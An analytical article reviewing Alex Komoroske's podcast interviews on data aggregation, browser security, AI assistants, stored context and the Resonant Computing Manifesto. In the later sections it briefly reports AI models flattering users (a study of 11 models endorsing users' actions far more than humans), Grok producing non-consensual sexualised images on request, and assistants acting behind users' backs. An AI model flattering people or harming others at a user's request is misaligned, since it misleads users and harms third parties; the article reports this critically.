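# Alex Komoroske's interviews on AI platforms and user agency

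## Who Alex Komoroske is and which interviews he has given

Alex Komoroske runs Common Tools, a company building software that uses AI on its user's behalf. He previously managed products at Google for 13 years and led corporate strategy at Stripe, a payments company. In podcast interviews from 2024 to 2026, he has argued that the web's security rules helped a few companies gather most personal data, that AI assistants are likely to do the same, and that a different design could make AI accountable to the person using it. He nearly always uses "AI" to mean large language models (LLMs), systems trained on text that produce text in reply, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

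Komoroske's background is in product management, not AI research. His arguments draw on what he thinks he learned about organisations and the web, so they depend heavily on whether those lessons apply to AI.

### Career

Komoroske was interested in systems that nobody runs before he became a product manager. In *Alex Komoroske*, a mid-2024 interview with the podcaster Eric Jorgenson, he said he had read in high school about complex adaptive systems, which are collections of many parts, such as ant colonies, where order arises without anyone planning it. He once spent a week at the beach indoors, programming a model of an ant colony. He wrote his undergraduate thesis on how power emerges in Wikipedia's user community. At the time, he thought the thesis was a waste because he was about to become a product manager and had no computer science degree.

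Komoroske joined Google as an intern in 2007, through a programme that put about 45 people a year straight from university into product jobs, as he told Spencer Greenberg in Clearer Thinking's *Do organizations have to get slower as they grow?* (2022). He later helped run the programme. At Google he worked on Search, DoubleClick (Google's advertising technology), Chrome's Open Web Platform and augmented reality in Google Maps, according to Lenny's Newsletter's *Thinking like a gardener not a builder, organizing teams like slime mold*. He left as a director of product management and became head of corporate strategy at Stripe, where he stayed for three years, according to Jorgenson.

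Komoroske's job on Chrome is the most relevant to his later views. A new web page feature is of limited use until rival browsers adopt it, and he told Jorgenson that he spent years working out how to get competitors to do things that were good for the web but bad for their business. He also learned there to design for the worst case. He told Greenberg that each new feature had to be safe even if the page using it was designed to hurt the reader.

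### Common Tools

Komoroske founded Common Tools with Bernhard Seefeld, according to Michael Garfield in *AI Doesn't Have To Be This Way feat. Alex Komoroske*. The 2024 interviews don't name the company. The show notes for Infinite Loops' *Alex Komoroske — Complex Adaptivity All The Way Down*, from March 2024, mention Google and Stripe but no company of his own. That summer, Jorgenson told listeners only that Komoroske was starting something "new and mysterious"; Komoroske admitted he was terrified and gave no details. By October, Lenny's Newsletter described him as co-founding a startup to reimagine the web for the AI era. The name was public by 9 July 2025, when Every's *He's Building AI for the Person You Want to Become* introduced him as co-founder and chief executive of Common Tools.

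Komoroske had made the reasoning public well before the name. He complained to Jorgenson that people now think of software as a phone app, which is the same for everyone, can't work with other apps, and is available only with the permission of whoever controls the operating system. He wanted software that could be different for each person. He said the place to start was privacy and security, because the browser rules that keep sites separate push software towards a few large, closed products.

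A year later he described the product to Dan Shipper, host of Every's podcast AI & I, as a fabric for a person's digital life, in which the person and an LLM-driven process both work on the same material. He acknowledges in Every's *Transcript* that such descriptions sound coy to listeners, but says the product is hard to describe because it is new.

Common Tools is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose that directors must weigh alongside shareholders' returns. When Shipper asked whether AI that serves society would have to come from something other than a startup, Komoroske thought it would not. He mentioned the charter but cared most that users pay, because he thinks a computer works for whoever pays for it. He seems right to put the charter second, since it lets directors pass up profit but doesn't specify what they should build. He still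 has a commercial interest in his argument, because from mid-2024 onwards his criticisms of AI products also describe the market his company means to enter.

### The interviews

The interviews shift towards AI around the middle of 2024. Greenberg's interview is about why organisations slow down. In September 2023 Komoroske recorded an episode on open platforms for the Boundaryless Conversations Podcast, hosted by Simone Cicero and Shruthi Prakash of Boundaryless. *The Platform Business Model*, an interview of uncertain date, covers firms such as Uber, Etsy and Airbnb. Jorgenson then gave roughly the last 20 minutes of his episode to AI, and from July 2025 AI is the main subject. The Slow Hunch's *Alex Komoroske (Common Tools)* (2025) covers topics from Komoroske's Wikipedia thesis to his plans for attaching rules to data.

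Komoroske appeared on two podcasts with nearly the same name in early 2026. Garfield hosts Humans On The Loop. Seb Agertoft, who coaches the founders of technology companies, interviewed him about the "hacker ethic" on Humans in the Loop. The latest interview in the table is *Ethics Have Become Optional in Big Tech. We Can Do Better* (2026), an episode of Revolution.Social, which Evan Henshaw-Plath hosts under the name Rabble.

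| Date | Podcast and host | Main subject | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2022 | Clearer Thinking, Spencer Greenberg | Why organisations slow as they grow | Full transcript |
| 30 September 2023 (recorded) | Boundaryless Conversations Podcast, Simone Cicero and Shruthi Prakash | Open platforms and how to tend them | Description and chapters |
| 21 March 2024 | Infinite Loops, Jim O'Shaughnessy | Complex adaptive systems | Show notes; transcript on Metacast |
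| Late June 2024 (recorded) | Smart Friends, Jorgenson | Systems thinking, careers, some AI | Full transcript |
| 3 October 2024 | Lenny's Newsletter, Lenny Rachitsky | Product management, some AI | Show notes; a transcript exists |
| 9 July 2025 | AI & I (Every), Dan Shipper | Common Tools and AI that serves its user | Full transcript |
| 10 September 2025 | The Slow Hunch | How AI handles personal data | Show notes and chapters |
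| 3 February 2026 | Humans in the Loop, Seb Agertoft | The hacker ethic and pro-social technology | Chapters and links |
| February 2026 | Humans On The Loop, Garfield | Alternatives to corporate AI assistants | Show notes |
| 26 February 2026 | Revolution.Social, Henshaw-Plath | Ethics in large technology companies | Show notes and chapters |

The date for Smart Friends is based on Komoroske saying in the conversation that Anthropic had released its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet the week before. Where the table has only show notes, chapters or a description for an interview, those sources show what he talked about but not what he argued.

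The Infinite Loops interview has the least on AI of the 2024 interviews. O'Shaughnessy and Komoroske talked for 1 hour and 26 minutes, and the topics in the show notes include builders and gardeners, a case against heroism, a case for noise, how to escape busyness, and two kinds of "magic". None of the topics mentions AI or data, and the notes don't mention Common Tools, though AI may still have come up in passing.

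A few months later, Komoroske explained to Jorgenson the two kinds of magic, both of which are ways of getting people to act together. He named them after wizards in *The Lord of the Rings*. A Saruman, such as Steve Jobs, has no self-doubt, and succeeds because enough people act as though he will. Komoroske added that most people who try this are just jerks. He didn't mean the name Saruman as an insult, since he had in mind the wizard before he turned evil. A Radagast, such as Steve Wozniak or Stewart Brand, sees promise in other people's work, helps it along and gives up the credit.

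O'Shaughnessy's notes also include the heading "Alex as Emperor of the World", but not the answer. In 2025, Shipper similarly asked Komoroske which single law he would pass as dictator for a day. Komoroske had none to suggest. He said he was so used to open systems that he never assumed he had that much power.

### Gardeners and builders

The parable of the builder and the gardener, which comes up in all three interviews of 2024, helps explain that reply. The builder carries rocks, gets stronger and makes steady progress, while the gardener seems to dawdle over pebbles. But some of the pebbles are acorns, and an acorn in good soil grows into something nobody could have assembled by hand. In Lenny's Podcast's *Thinking like a gardener, slime mold, the adjacent possible* (2024), he said that a builder's plan cannot produce more value than the effort that goes into it.

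Komoroske told Jorgenson that he used to apply the idea at work by spending about 70% of his time on what everyone expected of him and 30% on varied, low-effort bets, mostly on people and half-formed ideas. He then put more effort into whichever bets showed promise. In one example, whose details he blurred, a whole division was carrying out a plan that its members privately thought would fail. Komoroske spent perhaps 40 hours helping a junior but respected product manager write a short slide deck with a different strategy. People liked it, but nothing happened until a reorganisation brought in a new vice-president, who asked what to read first. Everybody pointed to the deck, and it became the strategy.

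Komoroske concedes that success from gardening always looks like luck from outside, and that people don't see the bets that fail. He doesn't say how many fail either, so the stories can't show that gardening works more often than planning. The better argument is that if each bet takes little effort or resources and a few can grow very large, the bets can be worthwhile even with a low success rate.

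He also tells of a large Google product whose leaders could not agree on priorities for a year. With no direction from above, staff fixed small faults and rough edges, and the product had its highest growth in daily users. The leaders looked for one major feature that could explain the growth, found none and treated the year as an anomaly. This was a single year at a single product that already had a great many users, and other causes could explain the growth. Komoroske told Jorgenson that self-organisation is good at improving something that already works and at starting very small things. He would not rely on it for a coherent, medium-sized result on a medium-length schedule, though he suspects that most such projects fail under any management.

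### The adjacent possible

The adjacent possible is the set of actions within reach that would almost certainly work if someone took them. Komoroske thinks technology companies greatly overestimate its size. People take this as a reason for despair, but he answers that the set changes with every move, because each step brings different actions within reach. A series of small choices that consistently lean in one direction can therefore lead somewhere that no single leap could have reached.

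Someone who always takes the most promising next step may reach a dead end. Komoroske repeated a story, which he said he could not vouch for, that some creators of the Agile method of software development had done this with their own product, starting with a large potential audience and iterating their way into a tiny niche. His remedy is a "North Star", a two-page description of where things might be in three to five years. Every reader should find that future plausible and worth having, including the lawyer and the person who has already tried the same thing at two other companies. The rule is then to take the most promising step among those that lead roughly toward it, and to revise the description as one learns.

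This is why he can call for a very different kind of software while declining to draw up a master plan for it. It also makes him hard to refute, because he can always count a disappointing step as progress towards a long-term goal that has since changed.

### Slime molds and the cost of coordination

Komoroske is best known inside large companies for a slide deck about slime molds. A slime mold is a simple organism that finds food and forms efficient networks with no brain or central plan. Researchers have had one reproduce the layout of Tokyo's railways. Komoroske describes it as many cells acting as a group, though he told Greenberg he was not sure whether it is one organism or a colony. In the deck, he uses it to explain why organisations slow down as they grow, even when everyone in them is able, hard-working and willing to cooperate.

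If each of n people has to talk to each of the others, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of conversations grows roughly with the square of n. Growing a team from 15 people to 40 raises the number of pairs from 105 to 780, more than a sevenfold increase. A meeting can replace many of these conversations, and Komoroske told Greenberg that the square is only an upper bound. He thinks real companies come closer to it than people assume, because the most useful information does not come out in meetings. Few people will say in front of everyone that another team is not up to its task, or that a job the leader thinks is easy is very hard.

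Distrust makes the problem worse. People blame traffic when they are late, but blame the friend when a friend is late. Komoroske said overworked teams judge each other the same way, then treat everything that follows as confirmation. Reports also become more optimistic as they move up the organization. A manager whose project is slightly behind marks it as on track, expecting to fix it before anyone senior looks. After this happens at several levels, the official picture can be far from the truth.

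Komoroske is generalising from his own years in large companies, not from measurements. He thinks big products can seldom be divided neatly into parts that separate teams can finish alone, which is the standard way companies limit coordination. A launch needs the infrastructure team, the lawyers, and a marketing team that is also handling the launches of 40 other teams. This is a fair reason to expect the effort of coordination to grow faster than headcount, but it isn't enough to estimate how much faster.

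Komoroske meant that when nobody knows what will work, leaders should give up some control and let people at the edges try things. Colleagues who had seen the deck sometimes concluded the opposite, that a "slime mold" project would need more spreadsheets and tracking. For familiar problems, he recommends ordinary top-down management. He originally used armies as his example of top-down control, until readers wrote to say that modern armies are much more like slime molds than he thought.

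Greenberg raised the worry that people with more freedom will carry out bad ideas or pull in different directions. Komoroske agreed that the risk was real. He proposed limiting the harm that any one team can do, through careful hiring and through infrastructure that makes it very hard to misuse personal data. His model was Chrome, which treats every web page as an attacker. He gave this advice about companies in 2022, and by mid-2024 he was applying it to software. He told Jorgenson about developers who were building systems in which AI agents written by strangers would work together. When he asked them what kept the agents from doing harm, they would say they would figure that out later, which he did not believe.

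## Why he thinks a few platforms came to hold most data, and why AI could repeat it

In July 2025, Komoroske gave Dan Shipper his fullest account of how a browser security rule from the 1990s helped a few companies gather most personal data. He means aggregators, which attract so many users that suppliers must come to them. This lets aggregators decide what reaches those users.

The term comes from Ben Thompson, who first set out "aggregation theory" in 2015 in his newsletter Stratechery. In *Defining Aggregators*, he gives three conditions. An aggregator deals directly with its users. It can serve one more user at no extra cost, because its goods are digital, the internet delivers them and software handles the transactions. It can also grow more cheaply as it gets bigger, because users attract suppliers and suppliers attract more users. Thompson's model case is Google, which doesn't have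 to recruit websites because their owners already work hard to be found through its search engine.

Thompson's theory doesn't depend on where people keep their personal data. Google, for example, meets his conditions even for people who never log in. Komoroske broadly accepts the theory and adds a cause of his own.

### The argument from browser security

In Every's transcript of the Shipper interview, the argument runs roughly as follows:

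1. Browsers keep each site's data apart from every other site's.
2. Anyone who wants to use data from one site on another has to move it there, which is laborious, and has to trust the new site with it, which is risky.
3. People therefore take each new use to whichever company already holds their data.
4. That company grows, and as it grows, the smallest project worth its while gets bigger. Many useful small features never get built.

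Komoroske gives the example of a startup that offers a clever new way to schedule meetings, when Google Calendar has a similar feature. Google already has a user's appointments, while the startup has none, and the user doesn't know how the startup protects data or makes money. Most people will pick Google, and they will be slightly more likely to pick it next time because it will hold more of their appointments.

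He calls this pull "data gravity". Dave McCrory, an engineer at the software company VMware, proposed the idea in 2010 to describe cloud computing, according to InfoQ's *Dave McCrory Unveils Initial Formula for Principle of Data Gravity* (2012). He argued that a large store of data attracts applications and services, much as a planet attracts objects. In the cloud, the pull comes largely from the fees that providers charge for moving data out, according to *An economic model for Data Gravity* (2020). Those fees are unrelated to browsers, so the browser rule is only one possible cause of data gravity, which can arise wherever moving data is expensive or difficult.

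For the last step, Komoroske borrows the term "Coasean floor" from the writer Clay Shirky, who named it after the economist Ronald Coase. Coase argued that firms exist because finding people and making deals with them in a market is expensive. In an interview quoted by The Technology Liberation Front (2008), Shirky added that some group activities would create value, but not enough to justify forming an institution. Komoroske applies the idea inside a company. For him, the floor is the smallest feature a company will consider, and it rises as the company grows, partly because of the coordination costs he describes in his slime mold deck.

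Komoroske describes pitching a product at Google, where other teams ask how many new daily users it will bring. When he guesses 50,000, they tell him they wouldn't do it for 50 million. If those 50,000 people paid $10 a month, they would bring in $6 million a year, which is plenty for a small company, but a small company lacks the data that Google has.

### What the browser rule restricts

Komoroske's "same origin paradigm" is usually called the same-origin policy. It generally prevents code from one origin from reading data that belongs to another. An origin is roughly a website. *Same Origin Policy*, a page from W3C, the web's main standards body, defines it more exactly as the combination of protocol, host and port in a page's address. Without the policy, a malicious page in one browser tab could read a bank statement open in another.

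The policy restricts reading data from other sites much more than sending data to them. A site can link to another site, show its images or submit a form to it, as Google's developer guide web.dev explains, and a site can choose to let others read its data. Komoroske therefore overstated the isolation when he called it "absolute" in *Why Aggregators Ate the Internet* (2025), published five days after the Shipper interview.

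His claim that nobody planned the policy's wider effects is better supported. He told Shipper that web servers originally gave everyone the same page. When cookies, small pieces of data that let a site recognise a returning visitor, were introduced, browsers needed a rule for which sites should receive which cookies, and the easiest was to go by domain. When browsers later let pages store more data, they used much the same boundary. W3C also concedes on its page that the policy stops sites from reading information that other sites legitimately offer.

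The bigger problem for his argument is that companies' servers can exchange data directly, without going through the browser, and the same-origin policy doesn't apply to them. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the standard way to do this with a user's permission. Suppose someone wants a printing service to print photos stored on a photo-sharing site. They log in with the photo site and approve the request, and the printing service receives a token, a string of characters that gives it access to the photos. The token can be limited to some of the data and can expire, and the printing service never learns the user's password.

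A calendar startup can ask for access to Google Calendar in the same way. Komoroske acknowledged this when he told Shipper that many startups begin by asking new users to sync their Gmail, and that most people, especially early adopters, don't really care. Shipper said he ran a startup like that.

Komoroske argues in his essay that such permission is all or nothing. Someone who lets an app see their photos is trusting whoever controls it, "now and forever", to do anything with them. He overstates the problem with access, since OAuth tokens can be narrow and temporary. But he is right about use, because no token controls what the printing service does with a photo once it has a copy. This is a good reason for rules that stay with the data, as Common Tools proposes.

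It is a weaker reason to blame the browser. If people hesitate because they can't control what a company does with their data, they would hesitate under any browser rule. A token also works only if the company holding the data agrees to accept it. Whether Google admits calendar startups, limits them or shuts them out is a business decision.

### Other reasons platforms grow

AI & I's description of the episode makes the strongest version of the claim, that the same-origin policy "accidentally created Facebook, Google, and every data monopoly since". In the conversation, Komoroske called data gravity "one of the drivers" of aggregation, but then added that it all arises from the security model. His essay is closer to the podcast's description, since it traces every frustration with modern technology to this one choice. The claim that aggregation had several drivers is much easier to defend.

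Facebook fits the stronger claim poorly. Komoroske himself explained its rise to Shipper without mentioning browsers. Facebook started at Harvard and spread to other universities, whose students wanted to be in the same network as Harvard's, and each new group made it more attractive to the next. This is a network effect, in which a service becomes more valuable to each user as others join. Even if users could have moved their photos to another service, their friends would still have been on Facebook.

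Google's dominance in search has other causes too. In the US government's monopoly case, the judge, Amit Mehta (2025), found that Google had paid billions to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. The deals kept rivals from gathering the queries and data they needed to compete. Scale matters as well, because search algorithms improve with use. Hovenkamp (2023) likens this to a network effect in *The Competitive Effects of Search Engine Defaults*. Google's explanation is that people use its search engine because they want to, as its vice-president Lee-Anne Mulholland (2026) wrote in *Why we’re appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*.

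A field experiment gives some support to both sides. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) found that making people choose a search engine barely raised the market share of Microsoft's Bing. But Google users whom the researchers paid to try Bing came to think better of it, and many preferred to keep it. Many users whose default the researchers changed to Bing never switched back, which suggests that they weren't paying attention. The researchers estimate that removing all these frictions would double Bing's share. Since trying Bing requires almost no transfer of personal data, data gravity can't explain much of this inertia.

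Komoroske likes the desktop file system because different programs can work on the same file, so data doesn't get stuck inside one of them. But Microsoft came to dominate office software on such a system, so letting programs share data isn't enough to stop one company from dominating, though it may help small competitors.

Komoroske has identified a real advantage for established companies. It probably matters most for calendars, email and documents, where a service's value depends on a person's own records. It matters less for social networks and search, the best-known aggregators.

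### ChatGPT as the AOL of its era

Komoroske's argument fits AI assistants better than it fits Facebook. Like a calendar, and unlike a social network, an assistant doesn't need the user's friends to join, and it becomes more useful as it learns about its user.

Komoroske separates the model from the context, the stored information about a person that is sent to the model with a request. A model can answer a request without storing anything. In *Why Centralized AI Is Not Our Inevitable Future* (2025), he accepts that it may be inevitable that a few companies make the models, because doing so takes so much capital. He objects to those companies also storing everyone's context, because a person who left would lose years of accumulated memory. The September 2025 show notes for his interview with Nick Grossman, host of The Slow Hunch, similarly warned that fusing data to apps could lock people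 into an AI "monoculture".

Komoroske told Shipper that ChatGPT is "kind of the AOL of this era". AOL brought much of America online in the 1990s. It was a partly closed service with its own chat rooms and keywords, but it led people to the open web, which no single company controlled. Komoroske thinks ChatGPT is introducing people to LLMs in the same way, and that the equivalent of the web has yet to appear.

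Komoroske compares the companies that make AI models to those that laid the internet's pipes. Laying pipes was expensive, and a pipe's owner lost the power to set prices once someone laid a second one next to it. He said these were bad businesses, but they left society with cheap capacity that others could build on. He expects a similar outcome for models because no producer has much of an advantage over the others.

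He also thinks we were lucky that OpenAI offered its models through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software send requests to the models, before it released ChatGPT. Every competitor now has to take open access into account, and he thinks it would be very hard to withdraw. If ChatGPT had come first, OpenAI might have had less reason to let others build on the same models.

When Shipper asked why AOL died, Komoroske said he didn't remember, but guessed that the web offered more possible combinations of ideas than any one company could pursue. He admitted that his belief in open systems might be "a hopeful thing", since open and closed systems tend to alternate and closed ones have dominated for about ten years.

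The comparison is also in tension with data gravity. AOL did not hold years of its customers' private reflections in a form that made its product work better. If stored context discourages switching as much as Komoroske fears, ChatGPT will be harder to leave than AOL was. He told Shipper that the closed path is the default, and he doesn't claim that openness will win on its own.

### Duct tape, gold and new continents

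A year earlier, Komoroske had given Jorgenson three reasons to expect a more open outcome. He began by saying that LLMs are a real advance, a "magical duct tape" made from the crystallised intuition of society that can join things ordinary software can't. He contrasted this material with an oracle. A product that needs the model to be right every time will fail its user whenever the model is wrong. He preferred products in which people supply some of their own judgment, because these can survive mistakes.

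His next reason was an analogy to gold rushes, in which most mines lose money. One well-known way to profit is to sell pickaxes, which in AI means infrastructure, but he preferred to ask what people will need once gold is plentiful. By mid-2024 several companies had models as good as OpenAI's GPT-4, so he thought a new company could assume good models would be available and build something that depended on them.

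Komoroske's last image is a continent where companies have already claimed all the land, as he thinks they have in today's market for apps. When the sea level suddenly drops, most people rush onto the nearby mudflats to look for shipwrecks, but the greatest value is on new continents that have surfaced elsewhere. Nobody knows where these are, so the best way to find them is for many explorers to set off in different directions and report back. This is an argument for letting many people build with AI without asking permission. It works only if they can get what they need to build, and he thinks personal data is the one thing they can't easily get.

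Shipper asked why anyone needs to change the underlying system if models are cheap and widely available. Small startups will build the features for 50,000 users that Google ignores, he argued, and some of those features will eventually have 50 million users. Komoroske agreed that open access to models helps, but said the security rules still hold startups back. In his essay, Komoroske adds that AI makes software almost free to write, but if every new tool is a separate app, people's data will be stuck in more places. Each tool still has to win their trust and obtain their records.

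This is a good reply for uses that need data from several services, such as planning a trip from emails, hotel bookings and a shared calendar. It is less convincing where one permission is enough, because startups that sync Gmail already exist. Shipper's company, Every, for example, sells an email assistant called Cora. Startups can serve many small uses on their own, as long as the company holding the data gives them access.

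### Whether good models are still interchangeable

Komoroske's claim that model makers have little edge over one another is only partly true in late 2026. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind the leading models. Thompson wrote in 2026 that the leading laboratories "will be fine" despite competition from Chinese models.

However, a startup only needs several models to be good enough for its product. A model that sorts appointments can be much worse than the best, but one that works unsupervised on a long project probably can't. Any level of quality seems to become widely available after a while, as GPT-4's did, but companies whose products need the best model have few suppliers to choose from.

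Komoroske wants people to be able to switch between models, which is easier if their context can move too. He complained to Shipper that ChatGPT adds stored context to conversations without letting the user inspect it. The programmer Simon Willison used a prompt to make ChatGPT write out its profile of him, which included an estimate of how many of his recent interactions had been bad. Komoroske returned to the subject with the journalist Robert Wright in November 2025. *Will One AI Rule Us All?* (Wright, 2025) includes chapters on how an LLM's memory "locks you in" and how to make LLM data portable.

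Assistants have become easier to leave. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini let users download their conversations, and since October 2025 Anthropic has let people export Claude's memory and import memories from rival assistants. Much of this is ordinary text, which any LLM can read, so it should be easier to move than a network of friends. Komoroske considers export insufficient. In his June 2025 essay, he says people truly own their context only if nobody else can see it and they can change services without losing their history. Export doesn't provide that privacy, and the Bing experiment suggests that many people will stay where they are even when leaving is easy.

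### Apple, and whether to change the law or the technology

Komoroske told Shipper that if he had a time machine, he would run onto the stage at the iPhone's launch in 2007 with a poster saying that this was going to be the most important computing device on Earth, and that letting one company decide what runs on it was insane. He blames Apple's decisions to require all software to go through its App Store and to bar other companies' browser engines, the part of a browser that turns code into a page. He concedes that the immediate effect was reasonable, since people could install apps safely, but he objects that a company he considers capricious then became the gatekeeper for everyone else's software.

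Apple's power here comes from controlling what people can install, and has little to do with data gravity. Shipper suggested that such power was a natural subject for regulation, but Komoroske said that regulation has second- and third-order effects. He prefers to find a technical change that alters how the whole system develops, and he couldn't name one law he would pass.

Yet a law undid both of the decisions he complained about, at least in Europe. The European Union's Digital Markets Act, whose main duties took effect for the largest platforms in March 2024, made Apple allow other app stores and browser engines on iPhones there. The Act also requires these platforms to let people move their data to other services for free, with continuous and real-time access. This comes close to what a calendar startup would want. But the duty covers only services that the European Commission has designated,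 which in 2023 included Google Search, Maps and YouTube but not Gmail. In January 2026 the Commission began to specify how Google must open Android features to rival AI services and share search data with competitors.

The main argument for such rules is that technology can't make a company hand over data. OAuth has offered a workable way to share it since 2012, but the company holding the data still decides who gets access. Common Tools could design a perfectly safe place to store someone's calendar and still depend on Google to release the appointments. A right to portable data would therefore help Komoroske's plan.

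Some arguments also support his caution. Thompson argues that if regulators break up an aggregator, another will probably replace it, because users choose aggregators for their better service. Tech Brew (2025) reported that the researchers behind the Bing experiment thought forcing Google to share its data with rivals might have only a minor effect on market shares, and that they favoured getting people to try the alternatives. Google objects that sharing search data would put Americans' privacy at risk.

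American courts have not yet settled the matter. Mehta's remedies require Google to share search data with competitors as part of a six-year programme. The Justice Department and a group of states are appealing against the ruling, which imposed only modest limits on Google's contracts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026). In May 2026, Google asked the appeals court to throw out the whole case (PPC Land, 2026).

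## What he means by technology that serves a person's intentions

Komoroske calls technology "intentional" when it helps people do what they mean to do. He thinks companies design much of today's software to hold attention instead. In July 2025 he warned Shipper that AI could target "what you want, not what you want to want", according to Every's transcript. He may look at a car crash if a feed shows him one, but he intends to spend time with his family, try new things and read views that challenge his own. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt similarly distinguished a desire, such as wanting a cigarette, from a desire about desires, such as wanting not to want one.

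Suppose someone who hopes to become more open-minded asks an AI to prove them right about a political question. Software that simply obeys would supply the proof, and Komoroske says LLMs will do this for almost any opinion. Software that predicts clicks would show whatever kept this person reading last time. A paternalistic designer would decide what range of opinion is healthy and show that. On Komoroske's definition, the AI should also bring up the evidence on the other side, because this user wants to be more open-minded, and the user's own aims set the standard even when their latest request doesn't reflect them.

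Shipper was hopeful because people can tell an AI what they want, whereas social media companies had to guess from what people looked at. Komoroske thinks the default is still engagement-driven design, in which a company measures success by how much people use its product. He explained on Galaxy Brain's *Grok’s "Digital Undressing" Crisis and a Manifesto to Build a Better Internet* (January 2026) that if five giant products compete for the same waking hours, each has to be a little more engaging than the others. He doesn't think this requires bad intentions, and told Shipper he would do what Sam Altman is doing if he were in his place at OpenAI. But he thinks LLMs make this design more consequential, because they can reword any message to suit one person, including a sales pitch.

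### Four features and five principles

Komoroske told Shipper that intentional technology has four features. Five months later, *The Resonant Computing Manifesto* (2025), a short statement of principles for software in the age of AI, repeated them and added a fifth.

| Feature in July 2025 | Principle in the manifesto | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Centred on the person | Dedicated | An assistant that also serves its maker's aims, such as selling ads |
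| Private by design | Private | A company file on the user that the user doesn't control |
| Pro-social | Prosocial | A product that pleases its user while cutting them off from other people |
| Open-ended | Adaptable | Software that does only what its product managers chose |
| None | Plural | One company controlling a digital space that everyone depends on |

The manifesto has 15 drafters, so not every word reflects Komoroske's views, but he seems to have been the main organiser. Willison (2025), another drafter, calls him its "lead instigator", and Techdirt's *The Resonant Computing Manifesto* credits the manifesto to a group he led. Mike Masnick, who also helped write it, recalled on Galaxy Brain that Komoroske had been having the same conversation with many people and brought them together in a group chat. They talked for almost a year.

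Komoroske had circulated a draft that October, in a post also called *The Resonant Computing Manifesto* (2025). In the draft, "dedicated" meant that software puts the user's "best interest" first. The final version asks for software that works exclusively for the user and handles data as the user expects. This is an improvement, because a parent or doctor can claim to know someone's best interest better than that person does. The final version also weakens "private" by making users the "primary stewards" of their data, rather than giving them full control as the draft did, since data often concerns several people.

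The pro-social feature can conflict with the others, because people can intend to harm someone. The Galaxy Brain episode opened with the example of X users who were getting its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of women without their consent. The host, Charlie Warzel, noticed that some of these users had the blue badges that X sells, so Grok was giving paying customers what they intended to get. Only the pro-social feature counts against this, so serving the user's intentions can't be the whole standard. Komoroske doesn't explain how to weigh the features when they conflict.

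The manifesto uses "resonant" for technology that fits people's deeper values and "hollow" for its opposite. Henshaw-Plath's show notes for the Revolution.Social interview also list the contrast as a topic. Komoroske says hollow things leave people with regret, while resonant things leave them nourished. He told Warzel that the two can feel much the same at the time. His test is whether, a day or a week later, you would proudly recommend the product to someone you care about. This is more useful than most of the manifesto's language because a company could ask its users that question. The test works less well when a product does harm that its users don't notice.

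*The “Resonant Computing Manifesto” is not very good* (2025) complains that the circle behind the manifesto needs a fancy new term every few years for a utopia it is always about to build. Warzel quoted a critic on Bluesky who thought the manifesto avoided the real cause, political power. Komoroske replied that some of the damage comes from ordinary product managers who try to raise a metric without considering the harm that might do, so a shared word for the problem could help. He said he was also working on structural changes through a new security model.

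His podcast hosts tend to be friendlier. Lenny Rachitsky, Simone Cicero, Seb Agertoft and Evan Henshaw-Plath all signed the manifesto, so their interviews are unlikely to be very adversarial.

### The model and the stored context

In AI research, "alignment" usually means getting a model to do what people want. Shipper observed that the field took up alignment because people feared AI would kill them, and that manipulative ads might now be a more likely danger. Komoroske answered that a model can have biases from its training, but he was more interested in the user's stored context, which holds the details of a person's life and keeps changing. He thinks the choice of model matters less if people can switch between several models that keep no information about them.

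Switching models helps when one has a fault that others lack, but flattery is a more general problem. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 50% more than humans did. Given 2,000 Reddit posts by people whom other readers had voted to be in the wrong, the models took the poster's side 51% of the time on average. Someone who kept their context completely private and switched from one of these models to another would probably still get too much agreement.

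Owning the context also doesn't stop a model from stating falsehoods, helping with a crime or doing damage while it carries out a task. Komoroske himself told Jorgenson in 2024 that an LLM is like a trained circus bear that makes porridge in your kitchen. It's a miracle that the bear can do this at all, but it might wreck the kitchen or kill you.

His emphasis makes sense for a small company that builds on other companies' models and can't retrain them. He also identifies a problem that a better model wouldn't solve, since a very capable assistant with a detailed file on its users could be very effective at selling them things. But that isn't enough to make the model the less important of the two.

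### Who pays for the butler

Komoroske thinks a computer works for whoever pays for it, and he explained this to Jorgenson with the example of a butler. A free butler is less appealing if your nosy mother is paying him, because he will report back to her.

Komoroske is wary of any AI that acts as a butler. He told Jorgenson that an agent has some power to act on its own, so it can also act behind your back. He prefers AI that extends what a person does, an "augmentation of your desires", to a separate agent the person has to trust.

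He considers payment "necessary, but not sufficient." ChatGPT sells subscriptions, for example, yet he thinks OpenAI is still trying to maximize engagement. A flat monthly fee removes one motive for this, because a subscriber who chats all day costs more to serve and pays no more. But the company still wants the subscriber to renew, and stored memories and pleasant replies both encourage that. Paying may not keep ads away either. In January 2026, OpenAI said it would test ads in ChatGPT in the United States for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan, and that its more expensive plans would stay free of ads.

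The claim that users must pay is harder to defend. Wikipedia, the subject of Komoroske's thesis, and Signal, the messaging app where the manifesto's drafters had their group chat, are both free to use. Both depend heavily on donations and sell no ads. Komoroske could reply that the donors want roughly what the users want. That seems right, but it changes the rule to require only a payer whose aims match the users'.

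A court-appointed defence lawyer is a more extreme case. The state pays the lawyer while prosecuting the client, yet professional rules require the lawyer to be loyal to the client. The arrangement often works badly when the state pays too little, but it shows that law can separate loyalty from payment.

This matters most for people who can't afford a good assistant. On Komoroske's premise, they would have to use one that works for an advertiser, an employer or a government. Charity may not fund assistants as easily as it funds Wikipedia, because every request to an LLM takes computing power that someone has to pay for. Public funding combined with a legal duty of loyalty to the user might solve the problem. Komoroske didn't discuss the problem with Shipper, and he is less likely to propose that kind of solution because he prefers technical changes to regulation.

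### Why he calls chatbots a feature

Komoroske expects chatbots to last, but he told Shipper that they are "a feature, not a paradigm". Every new message and reply in a chat is added at the end. He thinks this is excellent for starting a task, when nobody knows what structure it needs. For longer work, he wants things to stay in a fixed place where he can glance at them. He uses ChatGPT and Claude for important work and gets lost among dozens of conversations. The show notes for The Slow Hunch contain the same doubt about chat for complex work.

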